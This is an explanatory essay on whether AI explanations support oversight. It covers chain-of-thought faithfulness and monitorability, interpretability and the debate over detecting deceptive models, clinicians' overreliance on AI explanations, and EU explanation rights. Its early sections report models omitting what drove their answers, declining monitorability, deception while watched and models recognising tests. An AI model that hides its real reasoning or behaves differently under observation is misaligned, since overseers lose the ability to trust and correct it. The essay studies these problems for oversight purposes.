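All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came through a tool than when the user's message contained it, even with identical wording. The difference was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All the models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the user's views. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record it more often.

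Some of these answers may have matched the user's views by chance. Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the model took no firm side without the clue, but a model that picks one of two sides at random will agree with the user half the time. If clues from tools influenced the answers less, the chain of thought would have had less influence to record, which could explain part of the difference. Still, the result is consistent across models, and it is worrying for anyone who plans to rely on reading a model's chain of thought to oversee its work with files.

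These experiments used models that researchers can download, but companies often hide the full chain of thought of their commercial models. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tested six such models on questions about where things are in a picture and found that they used hidden reasoning on between 51.7% and 100% of queries, even when asked for a direct answer. On hard questions that the models got right when asked directly, their written reasoning misdescribed the picture in 0.6% of cases for GPT-6 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 19.1% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The best models therefore rarely misdescribe the picture, but the hint tests examine a different failure, in which the written reasoning may be entirely true but leaves out what mattered to the answer.

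### A less informative chain of thought

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful, because someone checking whether a model is doing something harmful needs to see only enough of its reasoning to notice the harm. Researchers call a chain of thought that reveals this much monitorable. Young explains that a chain of thought can be monitorable or faithful without being both. Baker and colleagues argue that unfaithful chains of thought can remain highly informative, while Meek and colleagues found that models can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor because they leave out key factors.

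In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's safety documentation describes the decrease as "substantial", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* (2026). OpenAI notes that the finding comes largely from adversarial tests, and that in its tests overall Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But the company takes the trend seriously and concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

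A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight. It is fragile partly because developers can lose it through ordinary design choices. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers a dispute over one such choice, the looped Transformer, which passes data through the same layers several times. This lets a model do more of its work before it writes anything. The safety experts Fortune quotes feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning from its text. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

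A regulator might approve a bank's lending system on the condition that staff read the model's chain of thought before refusing anyone a loan. The next version of the model could make more accurate recommendations but give staff less reasoning to read, and the bank has no control over that. The regulator would therefore have to test monitorability again with every new version.

### Swapping one idea for another

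A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer until it can predict the next token. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to ideas people recognise. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that most individual neurons respond to several unrelated ideas, but that researchers learned to find combinations of neurons that each stand for one idea. They found over 30 million such combinations in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more, which would mean they had found about 3% at best.

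A newer method comes from Gurnee and co-authors (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, who studied Anthropic's Claude models. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates the numbers at any layer into a list of words that those numbers make the model more likely to write, now or later. To build it, they calculate how a small change in the numbers at one layer would change the numbers at the final layer, and average the result over a thousand different texts:

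*J = average of (change at the final layer ÷ change at this layer)*

*word scores = W × J × h*

Here *h* is the list of numbers at the layer, and *W* is the table the model uses to turn its final numbers into word scores. (This leaves out some rescaling.) The averaging picks out what a pattern generally disposes the model to write, rather than its effect in one sentence.

For example, the researchers gave Claude the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens showed it at the middle layers.

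This alone doesn't prove that the model used the idea of a spider to get to 8. To check, the researchers measured how strongly the patterns for "spider" and "ant" were present, swapped the two amounts, left everything else alone and let the model continue. Its answer changed to 6. Over 50 prompts of this kind, a swap produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in the small model Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

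Gurnee and co-authors also swapped the patterns for the answers, to test whether the pattern for "ant" might simply include a bit of "6". Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then works out how many legs it has. In another test, they gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without letting it write out any steps. The model worked through the steps internally, and the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers.

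The same method shows how a model's account of itself can go wrong. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. It answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. In another experiment, the model had to break lines of text at the right width. Changing its internal character count changed the number it reported from 46 to 65, but not where it broke the line.

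The internal activity that produces a model's report of what it is doing can differ from the activity that produces its behaviour. The reports still have some basis in what happens inside the model. When researchers planted an idea inside a model and asked whether it detected anything, it named the idea in most trials. A model's answer about itself can be reasonably accurate about one part of its internal activity even if that part has no effect on the behaviour in question.

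The Spanish example also shows why intervention is necessary. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens both when the model named the language and when it continued the passage, but changing it affected only the naming. Someone who had only read the list of words would have wrongly concluded that it also caused the fluent Spanish.

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how much of a model's behaviour this research accounts for. The patterns that the J-lens picks out make up at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal numbers, but that isn't a share of behaviour. In the prompts that require an unstated step, swapping the part of an idea's representation that the J-lens picks out changed the answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the rest of the representation. Anthropic notes, however, that these patterns play no part in most of what a language model does, such as using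 correct grammar or recalling simple facts.

The J-lens could supplement the auditor's experiment at the bank. Suppose a model guesses an applicant's nationality from her name, her employer and the places where she shops. An auditor who changes only the name might leave enough clues for the model to make the same guess. Someone with access to the model's internal activity could look for the nationality there, swap it for another and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the model might still be using nationality in a form that the J-lens misses. The method covers mainly ideas that a single token can express, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Neither an applicant nor a bank that only rents access to the model can run this test.

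### Can anyone rule out deception?

Experiments on the inputs can answer many questions about an ordinary decision, such as a refused loan. Amodei and others worry about a harder case, a model that behaves well while people are watching because it has learned to deceive them. Such a model's good behaviour would be weak evidence of its intentions, and so would its own account of them. Amodei compares asking the model about its intentions to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, which may teach you something but is obviously unreliable.

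He argues that many of the risks of AI come from this inability to see inside models. Developers can't rule out behaviour that they can't predict, and people who doubt the risks can reasonably complain that nobody has caught a model lying or seeking power. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would be very likely to find such tendencies, and he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He fears that extremely powerful systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan is ready.

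He cites as evidence of progress an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Since then, the J-lens has similarly shown the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. It can also show when a model has recognised a test.

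Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied to Amodei in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. He now thinks people who make this argument hold tests of behaviour to a strict standard that they don't apply to interpretability. Interpretability tools make errors, and Nanda points out that there is no independent record of what a model is thinking to check them against.

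The hardest problem is proving that something, such as a pattern for deception, is absent from a model. Researchers can test a pattern they find by intervening on it, but if they find nothing, they may have missed it. A commenter on Nanda's Alignment Forum post suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Another objected that the part they think they understand could still contain things they haven't noticed. Understanding 99.9% of a model is also a long way off. A commenter estimated that the best explanations so far captured between 20% and 50% of the tiny pieces of a model they described.

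Nanda's and Amodei's positions are closer than their titles suggest. Nanda later edited his post to acknowledge that Amodei had not called interpretability the only reliable path. He is pessimistic mainly about systems far more intelligent than people, for which he thinks no current method would be reliable enough to give something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. For less powerful systems, he wants developers to combine many imperfect methods, including interpretability. He also admits that large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs he can't foresee.

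They differ mainly on how much to expect from interpretability and what to try first. In 2025 Nanda thought that reading the chain of thought would probably produce useful results sooner. He recognised that it can be unfaithful, but argued that a model probably has to write down its intermediate steps on tasks at the limit of its ability. Work by Gurnee and co-authors gives this some support. When they suppressed the patterns that the J-lens picks out, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on maths problems if it could write out its working. But Nanda's ranking looks less secure now that OpenAI has reported a decline in monitorability and called for other methods.

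His doubts about interpretability have held up better. By December 2025, Nanda's team had given up trying to understand models completely and was working on narrower problems where it could measure success (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). The J-lens is an advance and arrived sooner than a pessimist might have expected. But it finds only some of what is in a model, so failing to find something with it doesn't prove that the thing is absent.

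Amodei did not want governments to require companies to scan their models, since it was unclear what such a law should require. He preferred making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. A company could comply by reporting that it had looked for signs of deception and found none. If Nanda is right, a regulator would not learn much from that report unless the company also showed how often the same tools find deception that someone has deliberately planted in a model.

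## What people do with the explanations they are given

If a bank requires its staff to read a model's reasoning before they refuse anyone a loan, it is relying on them to notice when the model is wrong. If they accept every recommendation, the explanations make no difference, however faithful they are. Even if people need explanations to oversee a model, explanations may not be enough for them to do it well. Researchers have tested whether explanations improve oversight, mostly in medicine, where they can compare each decision with a known diagnosis.

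Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how much it reduces harm. EU law requires such oversight for high-risk AI systems. At a minimum, a person takes over when the system fails. A more demanding aim is for the person to detect and override its errors, and the most demanding is for the person and the system together to do better than either would alone. They say only that explainability "may be" a prerequisite for this. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

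### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

An explanation can make people worse at catching a model's errors without changing their overall accuracy. Suppose a model advises doctors on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. With the advice alone, the doctors get 90% of those 80 patients right and 60% of the other 20. When they also see an explanation, they get 96% of the 80 and 36% of the 20 right, so their total stays at 84 patients.

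*advice only: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%*

*advice and explanation: 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 36 = 84%*

The explanation has only made the doctors agree with the model more often. If the hospital then uses the model on patients for whom it is right half the time, the doctors' accuracy falls to 75% without the explanation and to 66% with it.

A good experiment therefore measures accuracy with no AI, with advice, and with advice plus an explanation, and scores right and wrong advice separately. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured these. In 20 of them, participants gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and could change their minds. This matters because someone who agrees with a correct model may have known the answer anyway. Two rates capture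 what the advice did:

*reliance on the AI = wrong first answers changed after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice*

*self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice*

An explanation that helps people tell good advice from bad should raise either the share of correct advice they follow or the share of wrong advice they reject, without lowering the other. Someone who always follows the model scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second.

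Some experiments can't detect overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a study whose participants saw only correct advice, so an explanation that just made them more compliant would also have improved their accuracy.

### Radiologists, neurosurgeons and insulin doses

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step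 reasoning.

| What the radiologists saw | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was right or wrong.)

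Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses, about the same as those who saw little more than the diagnosis. But they followed correct diagnoses more often, even when the reasoning was wrong (94% of the time, against 91% when it was right).

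The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also had better advice. GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 patients when it wrote out its reasoning and 15 when it didn't, and one extra correct diagnosis could raise a radiologist's accuracy by up to 5 points. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant benefit. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference, and step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead in a statistical model that adjusted for the quality of the advice. Although the experiment is good evidence that the format of the output matters, it only weakly supports the claim that explanations help radiologists catch errors.

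*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, describes one that separates the effect of advice from the effect of explanation more cleanly. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with the prediction and a heatmap highlighting the parts of the scan that most affected it. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The final 0.8-point gain was not statistically significant, and part of it could have come from having longer to look at the scans, since the heatmap always came last. When the heatmap led the neurosurgeons to change their minds, they were wrong to do so 31% of the time.

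Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless count this study as one of the 23 out of 34 in which explanations had a positive effect on decisions. Their total probably includes other studies where the benefit came from the advice rather than the explanation.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, deliberately gave doctors bad explanations. Eight clinicians first chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients without help. They chose again after seeing an AI's recommended dose, and a third time after seeing the dose with an explanation, with at least a week between rounds. Measured against doses agreed on by three specialists, their average error fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 with the recommendation and 0.89 with the explanation. Only the second improvement was due to the explanation, and it was not statistically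 significant. The four junior clinicians became more accurate with the AI and its explanations, while the four senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. Both groups became more confident, with average confidence rising from 7.18 to 7.79 and then 8.49 on a ten-point scale.

For ten cases, He and colleagues kept the AI's recommended dose but, without telling the clinicians, scrambled the explanation by pairing factors such as blood sugar with effects at random. On a score that combined accuracy and confidence, the benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes turned into a loss, especially for junior clinicians. The clinicians therefore responded to the content of an explanation, and not only to its presence. But they didn't disregard the scrambled explanations and rely on the dose, which was as good as before. The test was small and worth repeating with more people.

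The developers had adjusted even the proper explanations to fit medical knowledge, for example by discouraging any suggestion that rising blood sugar called for less insulin. Such adjustments make an explanation easier to believe, but they would tend to hide that mistake if the model really made it.

### Doctors with AI and AI alone

In all three experiments, doctors did better with AI and an explanation than with no AI. But GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who could see its answers.

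*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

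Since then, *AutoAnalysis* (2026) has repeated the exercise with AI agents that find new studies, extract the results and update the average, with little human involvement. It puts the gap at 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. The two intervals overlap considerably, so it isn't clear that combinations have become worse, but there is no sign that the problem has gone away. Neither average isolates the effect of explanations, but both raise doubts about relying on a human reviewer as a safeguard, because more of the reviewer's corrections are likely to be mistakes as models improve.

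A reviewer could still be worth having if she catches the rare serious error, but the evidence that explanations help her do this is poor. In a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from deliberately biased models. The advice made the clinicians less accurate, and adding explanations didn't significantly reduce the loss of accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues report a similar result from an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions. Heatmaps didn't reduce overreliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical scores, even though people had designed these explanations by hand.

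In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust found that explanations increased it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians accepted the AI's predictions in 86% of the cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong.

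Results from working hospitals are rare and inconsistent. When 45 emergency physicians received an accurate model's predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 patients, they didn't change their diagnoses. Another study, across three hospitals, reported a significant improvement.

### Why people follow bad advice

People seem to save the effort of checking an explanation for cases where they expect to learn something. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants gave an answer, then saw an AI's suggestion and answered again. In almost 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on this second step. They took about half as long when the suggestion matched their first answer as when it didn't.

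In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. The test was hard to pass because the case was easy and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. But if people skip explanations when they agree with the AI, explanations can't help them catch mistakes they share with the AI.

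Raees and Papangelis describe this as a trade-off between the effort of checking and the stakes. Someone will check an AI's advice more carefully before sending an email to her boss than when judging the mood of a tweet. The loan officer may have too little incentive to check, because a wrongful refusal seriously harms the applicant but barely affects the officer.

People can also treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Spillner and colleagues compare this to a chatbot citing a source, which people notice but often don't read. A reader who reasons this way will trust the system more after seeing any explanation, and Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, found that trust affects whether people notice errors. Doctors in their experiments accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when they had reported high trust in it, compared with 8%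 when their trust was lower. When they reported low trust, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

People who do read the explanation may find it persuasive whether or not it supports the right answer. Spillner and colleagues used highlighting, a bar chart or text to present the same information about how much each factor counted. Among people with no AI experience who read the text, 77% of those who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer when it was right, and 73% when it was wrong. People with AI experience who read the same text were more discerning, switching 51% of the time when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong, but they missed about half of their chances to correct a mistake.

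Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the ranked lists in the radiology experiment may also have misled doctors by looking complete. A doctor who sees five named diagnoses may pick one of them instead of asking whether the patient has something else.

### Making people stop and check

If people accept explanations because accepting them is easy, developers can make that harder. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with an AI that sometimes explained why its answer might be wrong. Each participant worked through 30 problems. Laypeople answered science questions, while doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

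When participants' trust was above 8, a counter-explanation giving one or two reasons to doubt the AI's answer reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. When trust was below 5, a supporting explanation, which argued for the AI's answer, reduced underreliance by 13–31%. Both kinds of explanation worked less well when participants saw them every time. Doctors who always saw the supporting explanation were less accurate than those who never saw one.

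A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced overreliance among participants with high trust who were answering science questions, although it gave them no new information. Some of the benefit of counter-explanations may therefore come from making people stop and think. Developers can add a pause to any system, including one that nobody can explain.

The explanations in these experiments couldn't have been faithful, because the AI was a simulation that chose between right and wrong answers by chance, and a separate language model then wrote arguments for or against its choice. The arguments still helped by giving people something to consider about the patient or the question. So an explanation can improve a decision without showing why the system chose its answer. A regulator can't infer from better decisions that the explanations are accurate, and an applicant can't rely on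 them to learn what counted against her.

This method faces practical obstacles. It requires asking people after every decision how much they trust the AI, because Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't reliably infer trust from behaviour. The participants also learned the right answer immediately, which doctors rarely do.

Two small studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues made doctors compare alternatives. One gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, and they became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the AI. The other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. These are the two studies with positive safety results, and both used explanations designed to discourage easy agreement.

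But examples don't always work. Raees and Papangelis list example-based and feature-based explanations among the methods with no clear effect on whether people rely on AI appropriately. They report better results when people had to think before accepting advice or could ask for a second opinion. They also think partial explanations are promising because these leave some of the reasoning to the reader. The two reviews are compatible if explanations help by making people compare the options, since people can ignore a similar case as easily as a heatmap.

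Developers can also make checking quicker. If people skip checks because they take too long, as in the trade-off Raees and Papangelis describe, quicker checks should reduce overreliance. A loan officer can easily check "two missed payments in March" by opening the file. With "Debts added 6 points to the estimated risk", she has a precise number but no way to tell whether it should have been 3.

Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which methods that forced people to think reduced overreliance on AI more than simple explanations did, but people liked those methods less. A company that chooses explanations based on what users say they like is therefore likely to choose ones that are less effective at reducing overreliance.

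### When explanations help

Readers need some independent knowledge to check an explanation. A radiologist can look at the scan and a loan officer at the file, but someone who knows only what the AI has told her can judge only whether the explanation sounds right. This creates a problem for training and staffing, because inexperienced people have the most to gain from good explanations and may be the least able to spot bad ones. The junior clinicians in the insulin study were in this position.

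It also helps if explanations use terms the reader already works with. Ud Din and colleagues compare three small studies of prostate scans. In one, ten radiologists found heatmaps and similar methods hard to understand and inaccurate about where lesions were. In a companion study, such methods didn't help radiologists detect lesions. In the third, seven radiologists scored the scans more accurately when they used explanations built from medical concepts. More detail doesn't necessarily help, since 28 clinicians in another study became less accurate when researchers gave them increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's breast cancer predictions.

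Asking people whether an explanation helped them is a poor way to find out. In one study described by Ud Din and colleagues, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood an AI's output. Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment found all three formats about equally helpful, although those who saw the ranked list followed most of its wrong diagnoses. A bank could learn more by slipping some wrong recommendations into its loan officers' work and counting how many they catch with and without explanations. It would have to repeat the test over time, because no study in the review followed clinicians long enough to show whether they got better at using explanations or stopped reading them.

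Even a careful loan officer who is given faithful explanations will miss errors that show up only across hundreds of decisions, such as a slight bias against one district. Gaube and colleagues treat the search for such patterns as a separate layer of oversight with its own staff and data.

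## What legal rights to an explanation deliver

A loan officer can usually ask colleagues why the bank's software gave a certain result. A rejected applicant is an outsider, so she needs a legal right to an explanation and someone to enforce it. In a dispute over a cheap phone contract, the EU's highest court set out in some detail what such an explanation must contain.

### A contract for €10 a month

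A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated credit assessment in which Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union describes what followed in its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. A company may still make them if, for example, a contract requires it, but the person can then give her point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

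Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. But knowing that the weights were equal told her very little about how each factor had affected her score. Suppose the company rates a person's age, address and sex from 0 to 100 and takes the average. Someone rated 20 for age and 80 for address and sex gets a score of 60. Someone rated 20 for address and 80 for age and sex also gets 60 with the same weights, but she loses most of her points for her address instead of her age.

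There were also signs that the information was wrong. It indicated that CK had very good credit standing, yet the assessment that led to the contract being refused had found her unable to pay €10 a month. The company may have described a different calculation from the one behind the refusal.

In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by failing to explain the score, or at least failing to say properly why it couldn't. The ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, refused to do so. The city thought that the company had already said enough, although it had said nothing new since losing the case. CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's list was long:

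- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value (if everyone aged 25 to 34 is treated alike, for instance)
- scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

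The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this CK could demand.

### What the Court required

Before the SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, a scoring company could say that it only supplied a number and that the phone operator made the decision, while the operator could say that it didn't know how the number was produced. In SCHUFA, which concerned a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to deal with someone, according to a summary by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2025). The ruling did not settle what the scoring company then has to explain.

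Legal scholars had argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. In February 2025 the Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". It reasoned that people cannot make good use of their right to contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

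The company has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. She must be able to understand which of her data it used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release, adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them. Companies can't avoid this duty by citing the complexity of their software.

The Court found that sending CK the algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. If she received a formula with 40 terms, she could perhaps recalculate her score, but she would still have to work out for herself what had counted against her, a task the ruling assigns to the company.

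The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, the kind Wachter and colleagues had proposed in 2017. It probably wouldn't help CK get a contract next time, because people can't change their age and are unlikely to move house for a phone contract. But it could help her object. If the company had to tell her that a man with the same details would have passed, she would have the start of a discrimination claim. The Court did not say which data the company has to vary, though, so the company could choose an example that doesn't suggest discrimination.

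### Can she check it?

The expert wanted CK to have the formula and other scores so she could verify what the company told her. The Vienna court was also worried about verification, because it thought the right would be useless if companies could give false information.

The Court of Justice made faithfulness a legal requirement by requiring an account of what the company "actually applied". CK can also demand the credit profile that the phone operator relied on, and an explanation of why it differed from the score she had received. But the Court did not hold that she must get enough information to verify the explanation herself. It treated checking her personal data as a separate right of access. She can therefore check whether the company has her correct date of birth, but not necessarily whether her age counted as much as the company claims.

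Austrian law made the problem worse by generally denying people access to information that would reveal a company's trade secrets. The Court held that a member state can't decide the matter in advance for every case. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

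This is a sensible compromise, because an independent body sees the information even if CK doesn't. But the procedure starts only if the company claims it has something to protect. If it sends a short, plausible explanation without making that claim, nobody automatically looks at the model. Arthur Cox advise companies to have simple explanations ready so that they can avoid disclosing their algorithms. That is reasonable advice, and a company that follows it may comply fully with the ruling. The companies with the most to hide also have a good reason to avoid the procedure, because an outsider would examine the evidence. A person who suspects this can still complain to the data protection authority, which can demand whatever information it needs.

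CK's case also shows how slow the process can be. The Court of Justice interpreted the law more than five years after she first won, and then left the Vienna court to decide the dispute. Most people would have given up on a contract worth €120 a year and found another phone company. The ruling will probably help people who can cite it in later cases more than it helps her.

### Article 86, phrase by phrase

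The GDPR right covers decisions that software makes on its own. If a loan officer seriously considers the software's score and then makes up her own mind, the applicant may not be able to use the right. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), creates a second right that also covers decisions people make with the help of AI. Almost every phrase in its first paragraph affects who can use the right.

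| Wording | What it means for a refused loan |
|---|---|
| "Any affected person" | The applicant can claim, whether or not she has a contract with the bank |
| "a decision which is taken by the deployer" | The deployer is the organisation using the system, so she asks the bank and not the software company |
| "on the basis of the output" | The software must have contributed, but a person may have made the final decision |
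| "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III" | The list of sensitive uses includes credit scoring, as well as areas such as employment and education |
| "with the exception of systems listed under point 2" | This leaves out critical infrastructure, such as systems that manage road traffic or electricity |
| "legal effects or similarly significantly affects that person" | A refused mortgage probably qualifies, while a badly chosen advertisement probably doesn't |
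| "in a way that they consider to have an adverse impact" | Her own view of the harm to her health, safety or fundamental rights matters, so she needn't prove the harm first |
| "clear and meaningful explanations" | She has to be able to understand and use the answer |
| "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" | The bank must say what the software did and how the staff used the result |
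| "the main elements of the decision taken" | The bank must say what the decision mainly rested on |

The last two phrases define what the bank has to explain, and neither mentions the model's inner workings. Suppose the bank writes that its software rated the applicant as high-risk, and that a loan officer checked her file and refused her because debt payments take 45% of her income. This covers the software's role and the officer's reason. It is close to Buijsman's recommendation to explain the decision rather than the model.

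It is less clear what the bank owes her if the officer simply followed the rating. "The software rated you as high-risk" describes the software's role accurately but leaves out the factors that led to the refusal. A court could well decide that the main elements of such a decision include the main reasons for the rating. The reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would support this, because an applicant can't contest a rating without knowing what it was based on. But that case was about the GDPR, which is worded differently from Article 86.

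The full text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, has two more paragraphs that narrow the right. One allows exceptions under EU or national law, and the other limits Article 86 to cases where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Someone in CK's position would therefore turn to the GDPR first. Under the GDPR, as interpreted in SCHUFA, CK could demand an explanation from the scoring company. Article 86 would instead give her a claim against the phone operator, if credit scoring for phone contracts counts as one of the listed uses.

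Other parts of the Act are supposed to help the bank give a good answer. Article 13 requires companies that sell high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the buyer to interpret their output, and to supply instructions covering such things as accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires these companies to design the systems for human oversight, so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. Both articles concern what the bank's staff can know and do, and neither gives the applicant anything directly.

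### Does Article 86 apply yet?

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment postponed most requirements for the high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It is hard to determine whether it also postponed the right to an explanation.

On the simplest reading, the Omnibus didn't postpone Article 86. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and none of the exceptions to the general date mentions it. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns more generally against assuming that the EU has postponed everything to do with high-risk AI. The lawmakers were concerned that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which has little to do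 with Article 86, because a bank doesn't need a technical standard to tell an applicant why it refused her.

The first of two opposing arguments is that no system may be legally high-risk yet, because Article 86 applies to high-risk systems and Article 6, which defines them, is in one of the postponed sections. This argument seems weak, because Article 86 identifies the systems by reference to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

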